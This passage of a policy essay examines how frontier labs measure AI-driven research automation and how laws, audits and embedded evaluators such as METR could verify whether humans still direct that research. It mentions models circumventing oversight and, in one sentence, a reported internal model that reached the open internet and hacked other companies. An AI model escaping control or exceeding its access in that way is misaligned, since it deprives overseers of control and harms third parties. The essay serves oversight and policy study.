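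Other figures measure different things. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model guessed in informal Slack polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR measured how fast the models' scores were rising on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

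| Figure | What it counts | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Merged code that Claude wrote | All the code merged |
| 8 times (Anthropic, second quarter of 2026) | Code shipped per engineer | Output from 2021 to 2025 |
| 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | Research work that Claude leads | All the research work measured |
| 3.1 to 1 (OpenAI, August 2026) | Workdays put in by agents | Workdays put in by research staff |
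| 12 times (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | Employees' own guess at their productivity | The same work without AI |
| 1.9 times (METR, October 2026) | Yearly rise in combined benchmark scores | Anthropic's rate before October 2025 |

Five of the six rows describe one company within about six months. Their figures range from a quarter of the work to a twelvefold gain, but they don't contradict one another. Claude can write nearly all of the code while people lead most of the research, if they give it detailed instructions. Engineers can feel 12 times as productive while the models improve only twice as fast, if most of the extra output barely affects the models.

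Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company as much. METR (2026) had already complained in May that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk.

### Eight times as much code

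In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise in code implies about how much faster the research goes. Kwa stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the maths but no second person did.

He divides a researcher's job into writing code and everything else, such as thinking, reading and interpreting results. Suppose every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and researchers used to spend half their time on each. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need twice as much code. Code output couldn't rise further unless people wrote code that no project needed. In general, the limit is one divided by the share of time that the other work used to take. For an eightfold rise, that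 share could have been no more than an eighth, which seems low for research.

So at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, and it matters which one. Code may be able to replace some of the other work. A researcher who used to spend a week thinking about whether an idea was worth testing can now have Claude build the test in an afternoon. Economists often model this kind of partial replacement with a formula called Cobb–Douglas. If code and other work have equal weight in it, and the amount of other work stays the same, progress grows with the square root of the amount of code:

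progress = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code would then give about 2.8 times (√8) the progress. (The 2.8 is an illustration, not Kwa's estimate.) But if the extra code is mostly worthless, it might mean almost no extra progress. A commenter on Kwa's note describes something in between, being able to test more product ideas than before, and more cheaply, but finding good ones about as often.

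METR had a more direct measure by November. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year on the company's index before October 2025, and have risen by about 29 points a year since. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup but stressed how uncertain this is. Globaia reports that the forecasting group AI Futures Project used METR's figures to calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is far below eight, which suggests that much of the additional code does little to improve the models, at least on the skills that benchmarks test.

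None of this shows who is directing the research. An engineer might ship eight times as much code because Claude quickly turns her own ideas into experiments, or because Claude suggests the experiments, writes them and tells her which ones worked. Kwa's method would estimate the same speedup in both cases.

If each engineer ships eight times as much code, reviewing it as carefully as before takes eight times as many hours per engineer. Engineers don't have those hours, so either people review each change less thoroughly or AI does much of the reviewing. This is one of the few conclusions about human control that an outsider can draw from published output figures alone. It fits Anthropic's admission that human review has become its bottleneck.

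### The lab chooses what to measure

Even an honest lab has a lot of freedom in how it calculates such numbers. For example, the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document Anthropic published with that model, gives an estimate of 1.7 times for Anthropic's speedup. METR got 1.9, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. When METR added other labs' models to the earlier trend, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR thought this lower figure could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has been catching up, or too low if other labs had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. An outsider can try adding the other labs' models but not the unreleased ones, and so could not have arrived at 1.9 alone.

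Anthropic had at least as much freedom in designing its automation index. It chose the month, the records, the categories, the model that does the rating and the wording of that model's instructions. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. But outsiders don't have the 15,000 tasks, so they can't rate them again to see how much Anthropic's choices matter.

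Anthropic would understandably be reluctant to publish all of the tasks, since they would reveal much of what it is working on. A smaller check could still catch a badly wrong figure. If an independent assessor drew 200 tasks at random and rated them from the original records, the sampling error on a share of 26% would be about 6 percentage points either way. That would be enough to distinguish 26% from 40%, but not to follow monthly changes. The assessor would have to choose the tasks and see all the records about them, since a lab that picked the 200 itself could leave out unfavorable ones.

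### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

Labs have commercial reasons to make their automation look impressive. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and its own engineers' reliance on Claude for 80% of their code is good advertising. Anthropic also planned to go public later in November 2026, in what could be the biggest initial public offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may pay more for a lab whose models speed up its own research.

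Labs also have reasons to understate their automation. Reporting high figures could lead to regulation, or force a lab to admit that it has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, as Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has. Managers may also prefer to believe they are still in charge.

These pressures needn't cancel out, because they affect different numbers. A lab gains most if readers believe both that its AI does an enormous amount of work and that people still make all the important decisions. High figures for output and a zero for full autonomy give that impression. Both may be accurate, but a lab would be happy to publish them either way. Outsiders can reasonably give more weight to disclosures that embarrass the lab. Anthropic, for example, had little to gain from revealing that only about 50 transcripts a week reach a human, or that its engineers can't keep up with code review.

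### Why labs publish at all, and what has come since

Anthropic says it published the figures because the world is considering whether to slow AI development and can't see what is happening inside the labs. It wants the public, governments and independent assessors to have better information, and it wants other labs to publish comparable measurements. It also says it would expect its own numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress five days before the post appeared, so the figures also support a policy the company favours. That is a reason to check them carefully, though a lab that wants rivals to accept monitoring has to show that monitoring is possible.

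Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and track figures like those in the post. If they can check the ratings against the original records, the index would no longer depend entirely on Anthropic's word.

The company has said it will publish the measurements regularly, but in November Globaia's chart of the index still ended at August. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of how fast its AI is progressing and where the company stands against its safety policy, according to a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat.

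Readers of the next edition of the index should check whether Anthropic has changed the categories or used a newer Claude as the judge. A new judge might draw the line between AL3 and AL4 differently, and the share of work that Claude "leads" could then jump without any change in how people work. Anthropic could rule this out by having the new judge rate the August data again and publishing both results.

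## What the law lets regulators demand

Anthropic can redesign or drop its automation index whenever it likes. A legal duty to report would remove that freedom, and a power to inspect would let an official see the records behind the numbers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that partly cover how labs use their models internally, and the European Union can now enforce its rules on general-purpose AI. Using every power available today, an official could learn a fair amount about how a lab says it manages catastrophic risk, but much less about who directs its research.

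### California's quarterly summaries

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes three duties on internal use. A lab must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally". The framework must also explain how the lab handles the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The lab must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses.

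Officials can see the confidential summaries, but these only have to cover catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The harm must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A lack of oversight therefore counts only when a model is carrying out an act such as a cyberattack. If agents chose all of a lab's experiments and staff approved them without reading them, the lab could leave this out of its summary unless its own assessment treated it as a possible cause of catastrophe.

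SB 53 gives the state office that receives labs' risk summaries no power to inspect a lab or request its documents. If a summary states that the risk from internal use is low because staff approve every large training run, an official might want to know how many runs they turned down last quarter and how long they spent reviewing each one, but she could not use SB 53 to get the records. The office must review reports of serious incidents, but it has no express duty to review the summaries. California's attorney general can subpoena records under other state laws, but an investigation normally starts with a suspected violation. Labs only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks, and an analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

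The other reporting duties mostly don't cover internal research. A lab must publish a report on a new model when it releases the model to outsiders, so it can use a model for research inside the company for months without publishing one. It must file an incident report only after injuries or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives the lab to subvert its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concludes that neither SB 53 nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model it was using internally had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies.

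SB 53's ban on false statements may be more useful. A lab may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a lab argued that its risk was low because people direct its research, the attorney general could challenge the claim in court. Labs can redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under the law, but they must keep the redacted passages for five years, which preserves some of the evidence. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it would protect managers who reasonably but wrongly believed they still controlled the research. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it applies to.

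### New York can ask for more

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no official can use it yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, legislators had already removed a requirement that labs hire outside auditors.

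The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's duties on internal use almost word for word, but gives officials slightly more power and resources. Labs send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can share them with other agencies, and need the office's agreement to use any schedule other than a quarterly one. Labs also pay for the office and must name someone to receive its inquiries, although the Act doesn't expressly require that person to answer them.

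The office can also write rules, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could, for example, require each lab to report quarterly how many large training runs it started, how many a person approved beforehand, and how many AI recommendations its managers adopted unchanged. These counts would be a short version of the decision surveys and permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose. A lab might object that the Act is about catastrophes and that choosing experiments is ordinary business. The office could reply that the Act already covers models that circumvent oversight, which a regulator can't assess without knowing what oversight exists. A rule that labs count their training runs would also be much less open to Hochul's complaint about vagueness, which would be a good argument against a rule that they report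 whether "humans direct the research".

The labs would still compile the figures themselves, and the Act gives the office no express right to inspect the records behind them. The office would therefore have trouble telling a careful approval from a nominal one.

### Illinois will require audits

Of the three state laws, Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, comes closest to letting an outsider see how a lab makes decisions. From 1 January 2028, large labs must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. The auditor's report must assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

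The auditor mainly checks whether the lab has complied with the Act and with its own framework. Suppose one lab, Alder, promises in its framework that two researchers will read the evidence before every large training run, while another, Birch, promises "appropriate human oversight". An auditor could find Alder in violation if it skipped the review for a single run, but Birch might pass even if its staff approved every run within seconds. A lab that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer Birch's wording.

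The state also sees less than the auditor does. The lab publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who still get a redacted version if they ask for access to the report. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that redaction could remove much of the useful evidence. Yet the Act also exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. Even with these limits, the audit duty "remains contentious among some industry groups", according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

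California has concentrated on making sure there are qualified people to do such work. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the organisations. Neither law appears to let an official send a certified organisation into a lab that hasn't invited it.

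### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of these states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Article 91 lets it demand the documents the Act requires a company to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can bring in independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, 200 times the most that New York or Illinois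 can impose for a repeat violation.

These powers may not cover a model that a lab uses only for its own research in San Francisco. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and Toner and colleagues doubt that the Act covers internal use outside the EU.

The Commission has a better case once the lab sells a later model in Europe. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. The Commission could argue that a training process nobody at the lab understands creates such a risk, and demand the approval records for the runs that produced the model. A lab would probably contest that reading. The records would help more than an evaluation of the finished model, because an evaluation can't show who chose the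 experiments.

The EU's code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply with these duties. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework and send the AI Office reports on their most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, the public might learn only whether the Commission took action.

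The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers some of the same ground as the Illinois audits. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to measures on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary, and it gives officials no legal means to make a company open its records if they suspect it has stopped supervising its agents.

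The table leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, since they mainly regulate the people who do the checking.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they disclose | To whom | Does it reach internal research? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on released models, serious incidents, summaries of internal-use risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Only as a source of catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
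| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | The same, if their models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Much the same, plus owners and contacts | The public; Department of Financial Services | As in California, but the regulator can add reporting duties | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois, framework and audits from January 2028 | The same size thresholds | Much the same, plus a redacted yearly audit | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general | Yes, where the auditor assesses internal controls | $1 million, then $3 million |
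| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Technical documents and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments and serious incidents; more on request | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office | Uncertain, especially outside the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Nothing that the law can compel | Not applicable | It covers internal controls, but only by promise | None |

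### Proposals to close the gap

Frontier labs have almost no legal duty to publish figures on their research automation, according to a report by the Institute for Progress. The institute wrote it in response to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of these labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The figures the institute would like labs to publish include how often people review or intervene in each type of task, how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people.

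Comparing the computing used for AI-designed and human-designed experiments would be especially useful for judging who directs the research. If the AI-designed share of a lab's experimental computing rose from 10% to 70% in six months, an official would know where to start asking questions. But the lab would need a clear rule for sorting experiments. If a researcher suggests an idea in one sentence and an agent works out thirty pages of detail, either could count as the designer.

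The Institute wants labs to publish these figures voluntarily and opposes a legal mandate for them. It wants Congress to require labs to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and what incidents occur. Two federal bills would do part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require labs to send confidential summaries of internal-use risk to the Department of Commerce and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about internal models, including any model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. Such a report would warn the government that a lab has this kind of model, but the government would still have to find out who was directing it.

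Reporting the automation figures should not be voluntary, because labs with weak supervision have the least reason to volunteer them. A reasonable compromise would be to make reporting compulsory but confidential. Chan and colleagues suggest confidentiality for the most sensitive metrics. California already has a confidential channel for summaries of internal-use risk, and adding half a dozen counts to those summaries would be a modest change to the law. The Institute generally prefers public disclosure, because it lets outside experts spot misleading definitions. But labs may be franker if their competitors can't see the figures, and a regulator could still publish the definitions.

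In March 2025, when the US government was preparing its AI Action Plan, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) recommended that the government measure how far the leading developers had automated their research. A lab might report, for example, how much of its research budget goes on computing and how much on staff. If the ratio of computing to staff spending rose from 4:1 to 12:1, machines would probably be doing more of the work. But the ratio wouldn't show whether the lab's senior researchers choose every experiment or approve whatever the agents suggest.

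METR also wanted federal surveys to cover research automation, including a Census Bureau survey that reaches tens of thousands of firms every two weeks. These surveys could show automation spreading through the economy, but their averages would not show what is happening at a handful of frontier labs.

### Cost, secrecy, timing and expertise

The cost of an outside investigation looks manageable for companies of this size. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took about $400,000 worth of AI model usage, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the state laws' main duties begin. The source of the usage is more troubling, since OpenAI provided it for free and the model came from the same family as the agents under investigation. New York and Illinois charge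 labs for the cost of administering their laws. If they ever add inspections, a similar charge could pay for them without making investigators depend on the company they are investigating.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. The Institute replies that most frontier labs probably already understand the general technical metrics, and that the public interest in a company's automation outweighs its commercial concerns, except for some cutting-edge breakthroughs. This addresses Anthropic's commercial reason for its redactions, but not its worry about speeding up other developers. Simple counts should be much less revealing. A rival that learned that managers had adopted 19 of 20 AI recommendations would not learn what the recommendations were. An inspector would need to see the recommendations themselves, which is a good reason to let officials read them on the lab's premises. Illinois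 allows labs to require this of auditors.

Rules can also come too early and measure the wrong thing. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a model below that threshold could do much of a lab's research. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them. New York's regulator, by contrast, can change what labs report without a new law. But if the definitions changed every few months, nobody could follow a trend. Still, a poorly chosen reporting rule does less damage than a poorly chosen limit on research, and the reports can provide the evidence needed to improve the rule.

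The shortage of expert staff is harder to solve. California and Illinois send their summaries to emergency agencies, and New York sends its summaries to its financial regulator. None of these agencies has much experience judging AI research. The Institute argues that even the federal government lacks the institutions to keep up. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The Institute had earlier called for a staff of 184. The center would place some staff inside the labs, where they could see major research projects and how the labs use their internal models. It would also write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs, which could finally give officials a standard for judging the figures.

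Illinois will rely on auditors for the expertise it lacks. This could work, but only if the state can read what the auditors find. The simplest improvement would be to let a few cleared officials see the unredacted audit reports.

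## Audits and evaluators inside the lab

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028. For now, auditors and evaluators get into a frontier lab only when the lab invites them, on terms the two sides negotiate beforehand. A poorly written agreement can leave the question of whether humans still direct the research outside the scope of the audit.

### What an auditor has to settle first

An audit's scope matters most, because auditors answer the question they agreed to answer. An auditor judging whether a model is dangerous could read thousands of documents without asking who chose the experiments. For an audit to test whether people direct the research, the agreement would have to name that claim and cover every step from research idea to trained model, including work the lab considers routine.

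The auditor then needs access to records and people. Approval forms show what the lab wanted on file, so the auditor also needs agent logs, messages between colleagues and lists of training runs to see what happened around each approval. Interviews can fill in what nobody wrote down, and they are more useful if the auditor picks the interviewees and no manager sits in. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers in October 2026 to allow private staff interviews.

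An auditor paid by the lab it audits has a reason to keep that lab happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, devotes an appendix to the risks of such "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives to them. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from labs, according to ETV Bharat, though it accepts access to their models and free tokens (the units in which labs measure model use). Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support evaluators in the long run, and proposes that labs pay into a common fund so that no lab pays its own assessor directly. But under this proposal the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund with its founding members' money, so someone would still have to keep the labs from deciding who gets it.

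Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, which CNA reports as a concern among experts. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a lab picked an evaluator for its skill or its leniency. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should have expertise in frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but an evaluator can also depend on a lab for access. METR uses the models and tokens it gets from labs for its wider research, so a lab that took offence could make that research harder. I see no sign that this dependence has softened METR's published findings about Anthropic, several of which are unwelcome to the company.

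Finally, the lab and the evaluator have to settle who may publish. A veto lets the lab suppress a conclusion it dislikes. If the lab can only redact, it has to leave the conclusion in but can still remove the evidence for it. METR has worked under both arrangements.

### Which kind of audit could test the claim

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels for audits, from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary, auditors at AAL-2 and above get deep access for months or longer. They examine the company's models, its governance, and how it manages risk, security and safety, and they have the authority to interview staff about how its processes work in practice.

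AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level I would trust to test a claim about human direction. At Birch, the invented lab, managers adopted 19 of 20 AI recommendations and started 14 large training runs under exemptions. An auditor who saw only Birch's approval forms would not learn of those 14 runs. With AAL-2 access, she could check a list of every large run for those without a form. She could ask the managers responsible, one at a time, who proposed each run, what else they considered and what would have made them refuse. Then she could compare their answers with the messages their teams sent that week. If several managers can't name an alternative, and the messages show that approvals came four minutes after an agent's memo, there is strong reason to doubt Birch's claim that humans direct its research.

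A lab determined to deceive its auditor might still pass by coaching its managers or holding the real discussions in a channel the auditor doesn't know about. Catching that would take a higher level of assurance than AAL-2. According to Bodkin and colleagues, nobody writing about such audits had proposed testing whether staff understand their work, which would take an oral examination.

Other standards require less. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could meet every item on the list and learn nothing about who directed the research. A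 lab therefore shouldn't offer an AEF-1 evaluation as proof that people direct its research, though this gap isn't a flaw in AEF-1 as a standard for testing models.

The same caution applies to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under it that cover model development. An auditor awards a certificate after checking that management processes exist. Birch could probably get one, since it has processes for approving training runs and granting exemptions.

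### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

A risk report is a lab's published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

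Opus 4.6 had already maxed out most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model as an agent). The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

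Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had a lower opinion of the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied less risk, so it could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR, which saw only summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to rule a higher risk level in or out, and asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

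Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one answer was missing. The mistake is small, but outsiders could not have found it because the correspondence that revealed it was private.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original lists the miscount as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its report, so it moved the miscount to an appendix, along with a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the scaffolding. The updated summary therefore raises no issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR recommends reading the original, which is good advice because someone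 who read only the updated summary wouldn't learn that the lab had miscounted its main piece of evidence.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. An auditor checking whether humans direct the research couldn't rely on such evidence, because using a model doesn't show who chose the experiments behind it. If the lab's evidence is weak, the auditor has to find better evidence inside the lab or decline to reach a conclusion.

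METR also disagreed with Anthropic that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. It argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people stayed in charge of the overall direction. An audit could therefore confirm that humans direct the research without showing that the research is safe.

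### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better access for its next large study. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is a little over half a year's work for one person.

According to METR's summary, which thezvi reproduces, the data it saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. METR believes that the two people it worked with most closely are the Anthropic researchers who know the most about measuring the speedup. They collected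 data for METR, analysed some of it and commented on METR's work. This probably saved METR weeks, but it also meant that employees of the company under study helped prepare the evidence.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speedup. It judged from interviews, surveys and internal data that AI now accounts for most of the speedup, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

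I find the doubling credible as a rough figure for progress on well-specified tasks. Another analyst with the same scores could repeat that calculation, but the estimate of the share due to AI also depends on how METR interpreted what it read and heard.

METR asked whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI and whether any bottleneck would slow it down. None of this tested who directs the research. The Indian Express nevertheless reported that human researchers "remain in control of the process", which goes further than METR's finding. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. People are therefore still needed, but they can be needed to approve and combine an AI assistant's proposals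 while having little say over which proposals it makes.

METR may have held some of the records that could show whether humans still direct Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it data attributing progress to particular employees, and the documents on autonomous research. With a different scope, METR could have picked the ten changes that improved Anthropic's models most and traced each one to the person or agent that first suggested it. That would test human direction far better than a survey, and would require little access beyond what Anthropic has already granted.

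### What METR found in the private report

The study also shows what an outsider can gain by reading unpublished documents. Anthropic stated in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

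METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded, as ETV Bharat reports, that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public sentence did match Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year.

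A lab could describe its human oversight in the same way. It might publish that "staff approve all major training runs" but leave out a line from a private draft saying that some managers had been approving them in batches. The published sentence would be true, but only someone who had read both versions would know how little oversight it described.

### More access brought more redactions

METR's four most recent arrangements with Anthropic differ both in what METR could see and in what it could publish.

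| METR's work | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the automation section, February report | The report, a private supplement and written answers | Veto and redaction; it used neither |
| Review of the misalignment section, August report | The internal risk report only | Veto and redaction; it used neither |
| Study of the research speedup, August to October | Internal data, documents and about 15 interviews | Redaction of anything non-public; it removed most of the best evidence |
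| Embedded team, announced in October | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto; redaction in narrow categories |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing from it or from the review of its February report. It redacted heavily only when METR saw the details of how the company improves its models. Redaction is therefore a poor guide to a lab's honesty, since a lab has no need to cut anything from a report by someone who saw little.

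METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures let readers see how much they are taking on trust. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it. Other experts might interpret this evidence differently, but they can't examine it because of the redactions.

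A lab will probably need to redact less from an audit of human direction, because simple counts, such as the number of training runs that managers refused, give a rival very little to copy. The auditor and the lab could agree before the audit starts that the lab will not redact these counts.

### What the labs promised in September, and what followed

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a lab for months with access close to an employee's. Amodei proposed the idea in his essay of 12 September 2026 and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Anthropic committed to the proposal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported independent evaluators with employee-like access.

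The negotiations were difficult. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. To judge a risk, an evaluator may need information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

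Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined kinds of redaction, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

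Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information stay off limits. An auditor checking whether humans direct the research could probably do without the first two. Legal privilege is more worrying, because if a lab's lawyers join discussions of major training runs, the lab might claim that the records of those discussions are privileged.

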